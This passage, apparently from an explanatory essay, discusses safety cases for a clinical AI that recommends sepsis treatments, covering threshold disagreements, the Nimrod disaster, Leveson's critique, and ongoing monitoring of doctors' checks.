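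Competent assessors may also disagree. Specialists have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, so two assessors could count different numbers of dangerous decisions in the same records. Festor and colleagues addressed this in their 2022 study by repeating the comparison at a range of thresholds. For three of the four treatments, the AI Clinician did better than the doctors at every threshold, so an assessor's choice of threshold would not have changed the conclusion. Repeating the comparison cannot settle a disagreement about values, such as how many rejected good recommendations are worth one prevented overdose. Assessors can at least write down what they would accept before they see the results, and publish any dissent.

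The worst outcome is a safety case that nobody uses to find hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards open or unclassified. Habli and colleagues cite the review as a warning that safety cases can degenerate into bureaucracy.

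Leveson, whose method was used to identify the hazards in the hospital example, has criticised safety cases. In a 2011 paper she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Her objection also applies to the AI Clinician. A developer could choose four dangerous treatments that its model already avoids and leave out hazards that are harder to define, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart failure. Festor and colleagues identify that hazard as one for future work. The best protection is to have someone outside the project try to show that the system is unsafe, with enough time and access to succeed.

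### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Habli and colleagues, who have spent years developing safety cases, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. British regulators introduced safety cases after the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957, the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Each disaster also led to other reforms, so if accidents became rarer afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much safety cases had contributed.

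The individual parts of a combined assessment have better evidence behind them than the combination does. The study of the other sepsis model shows that naming a hazard and training against it can make dangerous recommendations less frequent. The simulated ward study shows that doctors can catch many of those that remain. But neither study followed patients, so a safety case that combines them depends on the assumption that the results will hold on a real ward.

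A hospital can test that assumption itself. Burton and colleagues recommend using data from everyday operation to check the original safety case and update it where it was inaccurate. For the AI Clinician, the hospital could record every recommendation, the doctor's response and the dose the nurse gave, and compare each incident with the list of hazards. It could also run regular exercises with planted dangerous advice. If doctors caught 60% of this advice when the safety case had assumed 83%, the claim about their checks would be false, and the hospital would have a reason to suspend the system before a patient came to harm.
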